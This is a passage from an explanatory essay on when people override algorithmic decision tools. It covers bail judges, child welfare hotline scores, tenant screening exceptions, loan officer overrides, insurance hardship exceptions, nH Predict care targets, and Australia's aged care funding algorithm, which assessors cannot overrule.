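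Bail judges get misleading feedback. When a defendant on release is arrested for a terrible crime, he usually comes before a different judge from the one who released him. Angelova and colleagues looked at what judges did after hearing such a case. The weaker judges reacted to the other judge's error by detaining more defendants who had no connection to the case. Their release rate for these defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

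### Staff who caught real errors

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, which caused a tool to score some calls to the child abuse hotline using incorrect data. Researchers could later work out the correct scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato and colleagues call overrides of these wrong scores "corrective overrides".

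Nobody had told the staff which scores were faulty, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't match that information. They were in a much better position than the participants in the automation bias experiments, who could only reread the same facts.

The study measures agreement with the corrected score, which doesn't require data on what happened to each child. It therefore can't show whether the staff were right about the danger. It shows that they could spot a broken calculation, which is a different skill from improving on a sound one. A welfare agency also needs staff who can spot broken calculations, since software faults are common and a fault can affect thousands of files before anyone reports it.

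Managers at a car parts retailer also seem to have had some idea when their model was weak. The retailer sells nearly half a million parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000, so a model recommends which to stock and a few managers can overrule it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an article by the researchers, reports that managers' discretion improved stocking decisions for new products and for parts with volatile demand, where the model had little reliable history to learn from. Managers also overrode the model slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and nearly 6% higher when demand was volatile.

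The managers did far worse overall. They overrode the model in about 48% of decisions, and in 38% of all decisions they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was justified. In another 10% of decisions, they failed to override it when they should have. If the model's recommendation was sound in every case they wrongly overrode, following it every time would have been right in about 80% of decisions, compared with the managers' 53%. Some of the 38% may be overrides that went too far or in the wrong direction, so the model's true figure could be lower. Even so, these managers would have helped their employer more by overriding the model only on new and volatile products.

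### Pressure and blame

Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with their cash and suspected that the model was a way of selling them more stock. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores than for the company's own, but 37% of their overrides at independent stores removed a product that the model had recommended, compared with only 7% at company stores. Many of the products removed at independent stores would probably have sold. Managers removed them because they were giving in to the owners, not because they were worse at predicting sales for those stores.

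Judges have incentives too. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If so, judges sometimes follow an algorithm to avoid blame rather than because they trust it.

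*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. A court that measured good judgement by agreement with the algorithm would have recorded an improvement in the weeks before the election, even though misconduct hardly changed.

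### When people and models work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains.

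Two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues show when people and an AI do better together than either does alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. More generally, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were better at knowing when to trust the AI on tasks where they outperformed it, and tended to overrule it in the wrong places on tasks where they did worse. This is discouraging for an organisation that adopted a model because it outperforms the staff.

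In real courts the effects have been small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial to randomise whether a risk assessment was provided, which covered 1,891 pretrial cases. When the assessment was provided, decisions followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but the rates of wrongly predicted and wrongly missed offences did not differ significantly from those without it.

Recent trials with language models fit the same pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual reference sources, and took about two minutes longer per case. But they did no better than GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore supports giving doctors the model, but it doesn't show that the doctors improved on the model's answers.

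In another trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Half received language model advice with mistakes that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Despite their training, these doctors did not reliably catch the errors, and their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with about 85% for doctors who received advice without the mistakes.

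Both trials used written cases, so the doctors had no patient to question and no private information beyond what was on the page. A study of radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite suggests that such information matters, because an algorithm's prediction made the radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had background information about the patient.

Short trials also miss what happens as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi divide a tool's total effect into the effect of first use and the effect of habit. Suppose a tool at first raises a doctor's accuracy by 5 points, but after a year she checks its answers less carefully and loses 6. The total effect is a loss of 1 point, but a one-day trial would have shown a gain of 5. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the change in someone's unaided performance after long use of the tool. A hospital that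 expects its doctors to overrule a faulty model needs to know this effect, because the doctors may have lost the skill to do so.

### If the model can read the notes

The best reason for an override has been that the professional has information the model lacks. Older models use only the answers on a form, but newer ones can also process case notes, letters and transcripts. If Mrs Lane's assessor writes "daughter moving abroad next month" in the case notes, a model that processes them has that information too.

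Dyevre and Shahvaroughi expect machine learning to improve most on older methods when it has rich data such as text, sound or video. Criminal risk tools have mostly used a few recorded facts, and machine learning has improved them only modestly. In the bail study, a more sophisticated model with the same inputs as the points table reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points. Text could add more because it contains information the table lacked.

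Angelova and colleagues coded details from the judges' reports, such as homelessness and signs of mental illness, and added them to the model that predicted the judges' decisions. The model still explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage over the algorithm. This does not show that skilled judges see something no model can capture, because the researchers coded only certain details and their model predicted judges' decisions, which are harder to predict when the judge is good. A model trained to predict misconduct from the full report might do much better, since the judges had little other information and their advantage must have come largely from that report.

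Free text would also bring in some of the noise that misled the weaker judges. An assessor who was impressed by Mrs Lane's tidy kitchen may write that she is "coping well", and a model could learn to lower the scores of people whose assessors liked them. Staff may also write differently once they know a model uses their notes. An assessor who wants Mrs Lane to get care might use words that tend to raise scores. And the model would still have to learn from past outcomes, so it would have no more data than before on what happened to people the agency turned away.

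Someone would also still have to gather the facts. The model can use the information about the daughter only because the assessor listened at the door and thought it worth writing down. Meehl's followers would accept that arrangement. Once the assessor's observations are in the file, she loses her special claim to make the final decision, except when she noticed something she couldn't put into words or learned something after the model produced its score.

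Overrides also become harder to justify as the model improves. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the model is wrong in 20% of cases, staff have to find cases where it is wrong at least 50% of the time, two and a half times the usual rate. If giving the model the notes cuts its error rate to 10%, they have to find cases where errors are five times as common as usual, after the model has already used most of the facts that once helped them.

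## How organisations decide which cases are exceptions

An organisation can also make exceptions before anyone applies, by telling its software which facts to ignore. A count of overrides would miss these, because no member of staff departs from a recommendation. In *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon compare such exceptions with those people make case by case, using a study of American landlords. The landlords mostly check the same records (credit reports, criminal records and eviction histories), but some weigh each applicant's records themselves while others let software apply fixed rules.

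The researchers interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They chose some at random from rental websites and separately recruited people who were harder to find, such as small owners and senior executives. Interviews are good evidence of the reasons landlords give for an exception but weaker evidence of how often they make one, and they can't show whether the tenants who benefited went on to pay their rent.

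### Asking the applicant or deciding in advance

Landlords of every size made exceptions, partly because insisting on perfect records would often have left them with empty flats. Small landlords mostly decided case by case, and might ring an applicant to ask about a missed payment or a repossessed car. Ari Waldman, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, writes that landlords who decided this way were more likely to forgive even a serious criminal record if the applicant's explanation persuaded them.

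Large landlords mostly decided with a screening company which blemishes should disqualify an applicant, and the software then applied those rules to every applicant. Kiviat calls the results "systematic exceptions" because each covers a category of people rather than one person.

Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025) describes a companion article in which a large landlord turned away a mother of two who was in debt because she had recently left an abusive relationship. The landlord's employee sympathised but believed that fair housing law required the same screening for everyone. The law forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. It doesn't stop a landlord from asking why someone fell into debt, but a company that considers one applicant's reasons and not another's may find it harder to defend itself in court.

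Some large landlords accepted applicants with certain blemishes on their records if they paid two months' deposit instead of one. This exception helps anyone who can pay the larger deposit, regardless of what caused the blemish. A 2024 California law generally caps deposits at one month's rent to make housing more affordable. The researchers' findings suggest that, by removing this option, the law could unintentionally make renting harder for people with bad records.

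### Why landlords forgive medical debt but not evictions

Landlords overlooked a problem more easily if they thought that the applicant was not to blame or had reformed, or that the problem had no bearing on renting. Small landlords could ask applicants about this, but large landlords had to imagine typical applicants in advance, so they relied on familiar stories, such as the graduate who has not yet found a good job.

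Medical debt is familiar to most Americans, who know that an illness can ruin a careful family. Screening companies told the researchers that some large landlords had instructed them not to count it, even after seeing evidence that it helped to predict missed rent. Such landlords are giving up some accuracy because they think it unfair to hold the debt against people, whereas an assessor who adds a fact the model lacks is correcting a prediction.

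Suppose two applicants each had an operation that cost them $4,000. One still owes the hospital, while the other paid by credit card and owes the card company. Software that ignores medical debt will clear the first applicant and may refuse the second, although they owe the same amount for the same reason. Many landlords saw credit card debt as a sign of irresponsibility, but Greene points out that people often use their cards in a medical emergency.

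An eviction record can be misleading. A researcher interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation explains that landlords often file for eviction only to collect late rent. In Washington, DC, about 5% of cases end with the tenant's removal, and the rest are dismissed or settled. Many screening services still count every filing against the tenant.

Ms Reed, an invented tenant, withheld her rent because her boiler was broken, and her landlord filed to evict her. The court dismissed the case. A small landlord could read her letters about the boiler, but a large landlord's software may show only that someone once filed to evict her. The entry for a man who stopped paying and wrecked his flat could look the same. According to Waldman, large landlords made no exception for innocent tenants with past evictions because the same exception would have let in the worst tenants.

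This can be a sensible choice for a landlord with such crude data. Suppose 100 applicants have an eviction filing, 70 of whom would be good tenants and 30 bad, and the landlord considers accepting a bad tenant four times as costly as refusing a good one. Now suppose the courts had dismissed the cases against 60 of the good tenants and 6 of the bad ones. The table gives the cost of each rule.

| Rule | Bad tenants accepted | Good tenants refused | Total cost |
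|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone with a filing | 30 | 0 | 30 × 4 = 120 |
| Refuse everyone with a filing | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Accept only those whose case was dismissed | 6 | 10 | 6 × 4 + 10 = 34 |

The last rule is by far the best, but a landlord can use it only if the software has a field for how each case ended. The court has to record the outcome, a data company has to collect it, and a programmer has to let landlords filter by it. Kiviat presented an earlier version of the study at the NYU Furman Center's *Furman Center Spring Speaker Series* (2024), and the abstract for that event calls such exceptions "counter rules". Someone has to write them before the tenant applies, using the categories already in the records.

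Those categories may not match the distinctions a landlord wants to make. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025) discusses CrimSAFE, a program that sorts criminal records and puts traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord can't overlook one without overlooking the other. Other landlords don't try to make distinctions. *AI Tenant Screening* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) describes systems programmed to refuse anyone with a criminal record.

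Exempting a category of cases helps applicants only if someone thinks to do it. Landlords became more lenient about foreclosures on applicants' records after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people came to blame predatory lenders instead of borrowers. Waldman worries that executives mostly know the misfortunes of people like themselves, so their exceptions will tend to help such people. Applicants whose troubles are rare, or common only among the poor, have to rely on individual landlords to ask what happened.

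Lawsuits can also create exceptions. Fortune (2024) reports on a settlement with SafeRent, a screening company accused of discriminating by race and income. SafeRent may no longer include its score in reports on certain applicants, including those who use a government voucher to help pay their rent. Voucher holders don't need to persuade anyone that they deserve an exception, because a screening company can easily identify a voucher.

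### Overrides in lending

Many banks let loan officers overrule a credit score but require them to record why. On most credit scores a higher number means a safer borrower, and the bank sets a cut-off below which it normally refuses. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and Ms Ortiz, who missed three mortgage payments while she was in hospital, scores 600. An officer who approves her makes what lenders call a low-side override. An officer makes a high-side override by refusing someone above the cut-off, such as a man who scores 700 but whose employer has just announced that it is closing.

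The officer usually picks a reason code from a fixed list, which lets the bank check which kinds of reason are reliable. Suppose the bank approves 200 loans below the cut-off in a year. Their scores predict that 12% will default, and the bank accepts up to 10%.

| Reason code | Loans | Defaults predicted by the scores | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments caused by an illness that has ended | 60 | 7 | 2 | 3% |
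| Large savings | 80 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| Officer's confidence in the applicant | 60 | 7 | 8 | 13% |

The codes suggest that officers did well when they relied on illness or savings, but no better than the score when they relied on their own confidence. From the overall default rate alone, 14 of the 200 borrowers or 7%, the bank might conclude only that its officers have good judgement. The bank would want data on more loans before trusting numbers this small. If the pattern held, the bank could add illness and savings to the model and stop accepting an officer's confidence as a reason.

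High-side overrides, in which an officer refuses an applicant who scores above the cut-off, are harder to check because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem. The bank's records will therefore show officers' bad approvals but not their bad refusals. An officer who wants a good record may learn to refuse doubtful applicants and rarely approve anyone below the cut-off.

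Officers learn which override codes their managers accept, so they may start using "large savings" for many different cases. The bank should also compare override rates across groups of applicants, because an officer who asks only some people why they missed a payment can discriminate without breaking the bank's rules, even if every override she records has a good reason.

Many banks also limit low-side overrides to a small share of applicants below the cut-off, or require a second signature. A limit keeps officers from setting the score aside whenever they like an applicant. But if the limit is ten a month, the eleventh applicant may have a better case than any of the ten already approved.

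### What American bank supervisors expect

From 2011 until April 2026, guidance from American bank supervisors treated overrides as a sign that a model had limits or was not working as intended. Supervisors expected banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the cases turned out. If staff often overrode a model, or regularly improved on it, the guidance suggested that the bank might need to rebuild it. The guidance defined models broadly, and the text published by the FDIC (2024), one of the three federal supervisors, includes methods whose inputs are wholly or partly expert judgement, as long as the result is a number.

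The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced replacement guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the guidance jointly with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The announcement doesn't mention overrides. It withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring and an OCC handbook whose contents page lists a section on "Model Overlays and Adjustments".

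An overlay is an expert's adjustment to a model's output for a whole group of cases. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's loans in a town will default, but the town's largest factory has just closed. The bank's staff may raise the estimate to 5%, because the model learned from years when the factory was open. Unlike an override, this adjustment doesn't involve looking at a particular borrower. It is closer to the landlords' coded exceptions, and a mistake can affect many more cases. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* warns that overlays, shared assumptions and management estimates can create connected risks across a bank's models. If several departments adjust their forecasts because of the same mistaken view of the economy, their errors will not cancel out.

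According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the new guidance still recognises that developers' judgement is subjective and can influence a model's data, assumptions and design. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that banks should document, justify and evaluate their adjustments to models bought from outside suppliers.

However, none of this is binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI as too new, although the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use it. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A credit score would normally count as a model, but an instruction to ignore medical debt might not, even if it changed thousands of decisions.

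Supervisors have also become less interested in paperwork. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the OCC and FDIC told examiners in August to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts this with earlier attention to process and documentation. Examiners are therefore less likely to criticise a bank for a poor log of overrides unless the overrides threaten serious losses, which an unfair refusal of Ms Ortiz would not. Federal law still requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons, so a bank needs some record of its high-side overrides.

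### Extraordinary life circumstances in insurance

American insurers use a list of exceptions and also give customers a chance to explain their circumstances. In most states, insurers can use a person's credit history to help price car or home insurance, because people with poor credit tend to make more claims. In an earlier study of these scores, Kiviat found that lawmakers objected to them as unfair, even though they predicted claims well, when they seemed to punish people who had done nothing to deserve it.

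The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organisation of state lawmakers, responded with a model law that many states have adopted in some form. It requires an insurer to make reasonable exceptions for customers whose credit has suffered directly from what it calls extraordinary life circumstances. The list contains:

- a disaster declared by the federal or state government
- serious illness or injury, of the customer or a close relative
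- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an interruption in alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- involuntary loss of a job for at least three months
- military deployment overseas
- any other event the insurer chooses to accept.

Ms Ortiz would qualify because of her illness. So would the applicant who paid for an operation with a credit card, since eligibility under the law depends on the cause of the debt, not its type. The woman who left an abusive partner would find it harder to qualify. If she was married, she might qualify through her divorce, but otherwise she would depend on the last item, which leaves the decision to the insurer.

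The customer must ask for the exception in writing, and the insurer may require independent evidence of the event and proof that it affected her credit. The insurer must tell customers that exceptions exist, but a notice among the papers for a car insurance policy is easy to miss. Exceptions will tend to benefit people who read such notices and keep their hospital letters, as Aziz Huq predicted for appeals in general. The law also does not specify how large a "reasonable" exception should be, so two insurers could accept the same evidence and give very different discounts.

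### Rationing overrides

A bank officer allowed ten overrides a month has to decide whether to use one on the current applicant or save it for someone who may deserve it more next week. Pokharel, Das and Fowler model this problem in homelessness services. In the earlier example, where half of all decisions offer a gain and the average gain is ten weeks of stable housing, a caseworker with one override and two decisions left should use it now only for a gain of at least five weeks.

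When there are more decisions left, she should be harder to persuade. Suppose every available gain is either 4 weeks or 16, with equal probability, which keeps the average at 10. With three decisions left, she has to work out what the override would be worth over the last two. There is a one in four chance that the first of those offers 16 weeks, and otherwise she should keep the override for the final decision, where it is worth 5. Its value is therefore

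0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.75 weeks

So she now needs a gain of at least 7.75. The general rule, from Pokharel and colleagues, is to use an override when the gain is at least as large as the later gain the caseworker could expect to give up by using it.

A household that would gain 4 weeks gets the exception only if it is the last to arrive and the caseworker still has an override left. If it arrives earlier, she should turn it down, although its need is the same. This rule is efficient, but hard to defend to a family that has just been refused. It also conflicts with the idea behind the right to be an exception, that each person's claim deserves consideration on its merits.

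Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the best override rate does not depend on how large the gains are overall. If every possible gain doubles, the value of waiting doubles too, so the caseworker should override just as often. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that little is at stake. The best rate does depend on how unequal the gains are. In one of their simulations, making very large gains more common while keeping the average the same led the ideal caseworker to use 16% fewer overrides in the first of two periods.

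The St Louis records cover 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers had no scoring tool to override. To infer caseworkers' usual rule, the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted a decision as an upgrade if the tree predicted an emergency shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing, and as rationing if the reverse happened.

After about four more households than usual left transitional housing, the odds of rationing the following week were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade were about 10% higher, though this result could more easily be due to chance. After about six more households than usual left emergency shelters, the odds of rationing were 16% higher and the odds of an upgrade were 16% lower. Decisions shifted towards newly free places even after allowing for what the usual rule would have done.

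The researchers point out that the figures fit their model but also fit the simpler idea that people use discretion differently when places are scarce. They are also cautious about the rise in overrides on Mondays, when the odds of an override were 24% higher than on other weekdays. Extra work alone can't explain this, because they measured overrides as a share of the day's placements. But households that had waited all weekend may have been in worse shape, so caseworkers may have seen more cases that the usual rule did not suit.

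### Staying close to nH Predict

An employer can also limit exceptions without mentioning them, by setting a target for how closely staff must follow the model. The best-known example involves nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth owns. The tool compares a patient who has just left hospital with millions of earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care in a nursing home. Many of these patients have Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of public health insurance for older people.

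In 2023 the health news outlet STAT described an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, for whom naviHealth's algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she was still in severe pain and could not dress herself. STAT later reported that naviHealth's managers had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and then tightened the target to 1%. Former employees said that staff who strayed from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal.

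A target like this works much like an override budget. Suppose it applies to a case manager's patients as a group, and she has 20 patients with an average estimate of 20 days, or 400 days in total. A 3% margin allows her 12 extra days, and a 1% margin allows only 4. If one patient develops an infection and needs another week, she misses the tighter target unless others go home sooner than estimated. Even if the estimates are right on average, the target gives her a reason to doubt that the patient needs the extra week before questioning the estimate.

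UnitedHealth says instead that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But a guide can still determine the result if managers measure staff by how closely they follow it. The reports rely largely on internal documents and former employees, and they don't show how often patients lost care they should have had.

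Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed, and nobody outside the company would check the other 9,980 refusals. The figures don't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

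In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue: that the company broke its contracts with patients and that it failed to deal with them in good faith. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true, because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead.

### The screens of the disability claims tool

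Software can limit exceptions even when nobody sets a target. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes eCAT, which examiners must use when they first decide a claim for American disability benefits. It doesn't score anybody. It leads the examiner through the five questions that the regulations require:

1. Is the claimant working?
2. Is the condition severe?
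3. Is it on an official list of disabling conditions?
4. Can the claimant still do their old job?
5. Can they do any other job?

Each step has screens with required fields, which determine the order in which the examiner considers the evidence, her options at each point and how she explains her answer. eCAT turns her entries into a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation. If a claimant appeals, judges rely heavily on that document. Talbert is concerned about reasoning that the law allows but the screens leave out. It would not appear in the explanation, so a judge would have no reason to ask about it, and the claimant would not know that the examiner had never considered it.

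Talbert's main example is a change to eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using rule 204.00 to decide a claim. Under that rule, someone who can still do heavy work is generally not disabled. The agency made the change without amending the regulation, which shows that programmers can alter how a legal rule works across a whole country. But preventing an accidental refusal is also a good use of software, and Talbert does not show that the change led to worse decisions. His article is an argument about administrative law and does not count the claims that eCAT's design has affected.

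Talbert considers another case stronger because Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed an outcome altogether. American immigration officers use a tool that recommends whether to detain someone. The agency took away the option to recommend release, and Talbert cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases.

If an agency ordered its staff never to make exceptions, an English claimant could challenge the order under the rule against fettering discretion. Software that gives staff no option to make an exception has much the same effect, but leaves no order to challenge. Staff cannot make an exception even when they want to, as with the Australian aged care tool that clinicians cannot overrule.

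Talbert wants agencies to disclose how such tools restrict their staff, and to consider consulting the public before a major change. He would limit this to tools that officials must use in decisions about legally protected interests, that rule out lawful reasoning, and that produce the record a court will review. The test would exclude minor changes to a form, but also some important changes, since moving a threshold can change thousands of decisions without ruling out any line of reasoning.

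### Who each method notices and what record it leaves

The methods differ in whose circumstances they take into account and in how easily anyone can check the result afterwards.

| Method | Who is noticed | Who is missed | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord asks what happened | People who can explain themselves to someone willing to listen | People the landlord distrusts or never rings | Often none |
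| Software ignores a category | Everyone in the category, without asking | People with the same problem under another label | A rule that applies to every file |
| A loan officer overrides a score | People whose circumstances an officer looks into | People who apply after the limit is reached | A reason code and, for approvals, the result |
| An insurer accepts listed life events | People who ask and have evidence | People who never see the notice | The request, the evidence and the answer |
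| A target or screen discourages exceptions | People the model already suits | Most people it does not suit | A file that looks like agreement |

Exceptions written into software are the easiest to test. A large landlord could run last year's applications through its software with and without the exemption for medical debt to see who gained and which groups they belonged to. It could test a proposed exemption the same way. When a small landlord relies on telephone calls instead, no one can rerun them. She may, without knowing it, have forgiven a drug conviction for one applicant and held it against another because of his race.

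But a coded exception helps only with problems that somebody anticipated. Adding a box to Mrs Lane's form to show that a carer is about to leave would not help someone whose neighbour had quietly stopped bringing meals. If assessors can also make exceptions and record the reason in their own words, the agency could read those reasons once a year and add a box for any that recur.

Such a log has to include exceptions that staff wanted to make but could not. If assessors at Mrs Lane's agency have a target for agreeing with the score, or their screen lacks the option they need, their files will show few overrides and the score will appear to suit nearly everyone. The agency could ask them to mark each case they would have decided differently, and not show those marks to the managers who assess their performance.

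## Who answers when a model's limits are passed and not admitted

When an assessor flags a file she would have decided differently, she gives her agency a reason to doubt its model. The agency may already have other reasons, such as a consultant's warning, a run of successful appeals or advice from its own lawyers. If it keeps quiet about these and continues to use the model, it may refuse Mrs Lane care because of a score its own staff could not defend.

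In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or organisation, has to explain and justify what it did. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman, can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may then face consequences, perhaps a fine, a dismissal or a lost election. Under this deliberately narrow definition, an agency that means well and publishes a great deal is not accountable unless somebody can question it and it may face consequences.

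All three parts can fail when an agency does not admit a model's limits. Suppose the developers never tested Mrs Lane's score on people who were about to lose a carer, and nobody told her assessor. The assessor can't explain the refusal properly. An appeal panel doesn't know to ask about the missing test, so it checks whether the assessor filled in the form correctly and upholds the decision. Mrs Lane goes without care, and the director who could change the model hears only that the panel found no error.

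Bovens also discusses what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say that someone else made the important choice. Automation involves more people, and they are harder to find. They include system designers, whom courts and parliaments seldom question. In a 2002 article on Dutch student grants and traffic fines, Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers had moved discretion from the officials who met the public to these designers.

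### A trial of 22,002 assessments

Australia's system of home care for older people has moved discretion in this way. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, an algorithm has turned those answers into a funding level, which the assessor may not change. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets each person's priority in the queue.

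The tool began as a reasonable reform. In 2021 a royal commission recommended that one assessment process replace the existing ones. For three months from April 2023, assessors tried out the new questions in 22,002 assessments. The health department planned to use the data to build a funding formula and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review it. A freedom of information request made part of that review public, in a bundle of internal papers that includes Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2026).

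Taylor Fry found some gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because the others did not meet the criteria. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial.

The consultants were more cautious about how the department might use the data. They mainly assessed whether the data were good enough to build a formula that would run alongside human funding decisions in its first year, and did not examine the formula itself. They thought it prudent to run any such formula for a while before letting it set anyone's funding. Their review, they wrote, did not cover whether it would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They also urged the department not to rely solely on their opinions or act on them without further validation.

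At the time, Taylor Fry understood that the department would do substantial testing of the formula and use the results to decide how much of the final decision to leave to people. But officials later told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was more than a year before the new home care programme began.

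The best test of such a formula would be to follow people after their assessment and see what level of help kept them well. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts used the answers recorded in an assessment to estimate how much support someone would need. This method is weaker but still useful, since Dawes found that equations fitted to experts' judgements usually predict better than the experts do. More seriously, the article warns that the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would. A formula fitted to experts' estimates should match them on average, so random error wouldn't explain such a gap.

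### The instruction of October 2025

In October 2025, two weeks before the new programme began, health department officials were deciding what to tell assessors about overrides. The updated manual allowed an override only to recommend a move into residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

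The officials gave a legal reason. The rules made under the new Aged Care Act set out the criteria for each level and, according to the Blackwood papers, did not allow approval of a level different from the algorithm's. The case therefore differs from that of an English council that fetters its discretion, because the rules had removed the discretion. An older person could still ask the department to reconsider the result within 28 days.

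The officials also prepared answers to questions they expected, including how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement to change its result. That answer began by citing the data from more than 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had reviewed the same data and had expressly declined to say whether the data could support a system without a human decision-maker. An assessor who heard the department's answer had no way of knowing this, so she could not tell the person she was assessing.

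Another prepared answer concerned Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Assessors could not override the result for them either, but could choose culturally appropriate tests when gathering information. The department also planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, though it promised to be "supportive and educational". It said it would also monitor the algorithm's results.

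### Complaints and reviews

Complaints began soon after the launch. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. She was alluding to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. One of the tool's designers, Lynda Henderson, said she felt "fury" at what the department had done with it.

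About 800 people had asked for a review by the time of the Hindustan Times article. Aged Care Guide gives these results:

| Result of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. The share of all results that were wrong may be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. The figures don't show whether reviewers corrected mistakes in the recorded answers or found fault with the algorithm. Even so, a rate this high gave the department good reason to check some of the decisions that nobody had challenged.

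The 215 withdrawals are the hardest to interpret. Some people may have obtained a new assessment, and others may have become too ill to continue or given up. Applicants often don't know how the algorithm reached their result, so they have difficulty saying what is wrong with it.

When clients and providers complained about poor results, the department suggested that assessors had made mistakes. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objected that the department had forbidden assessors to correct the tool and then blamed them for its errors.

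### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

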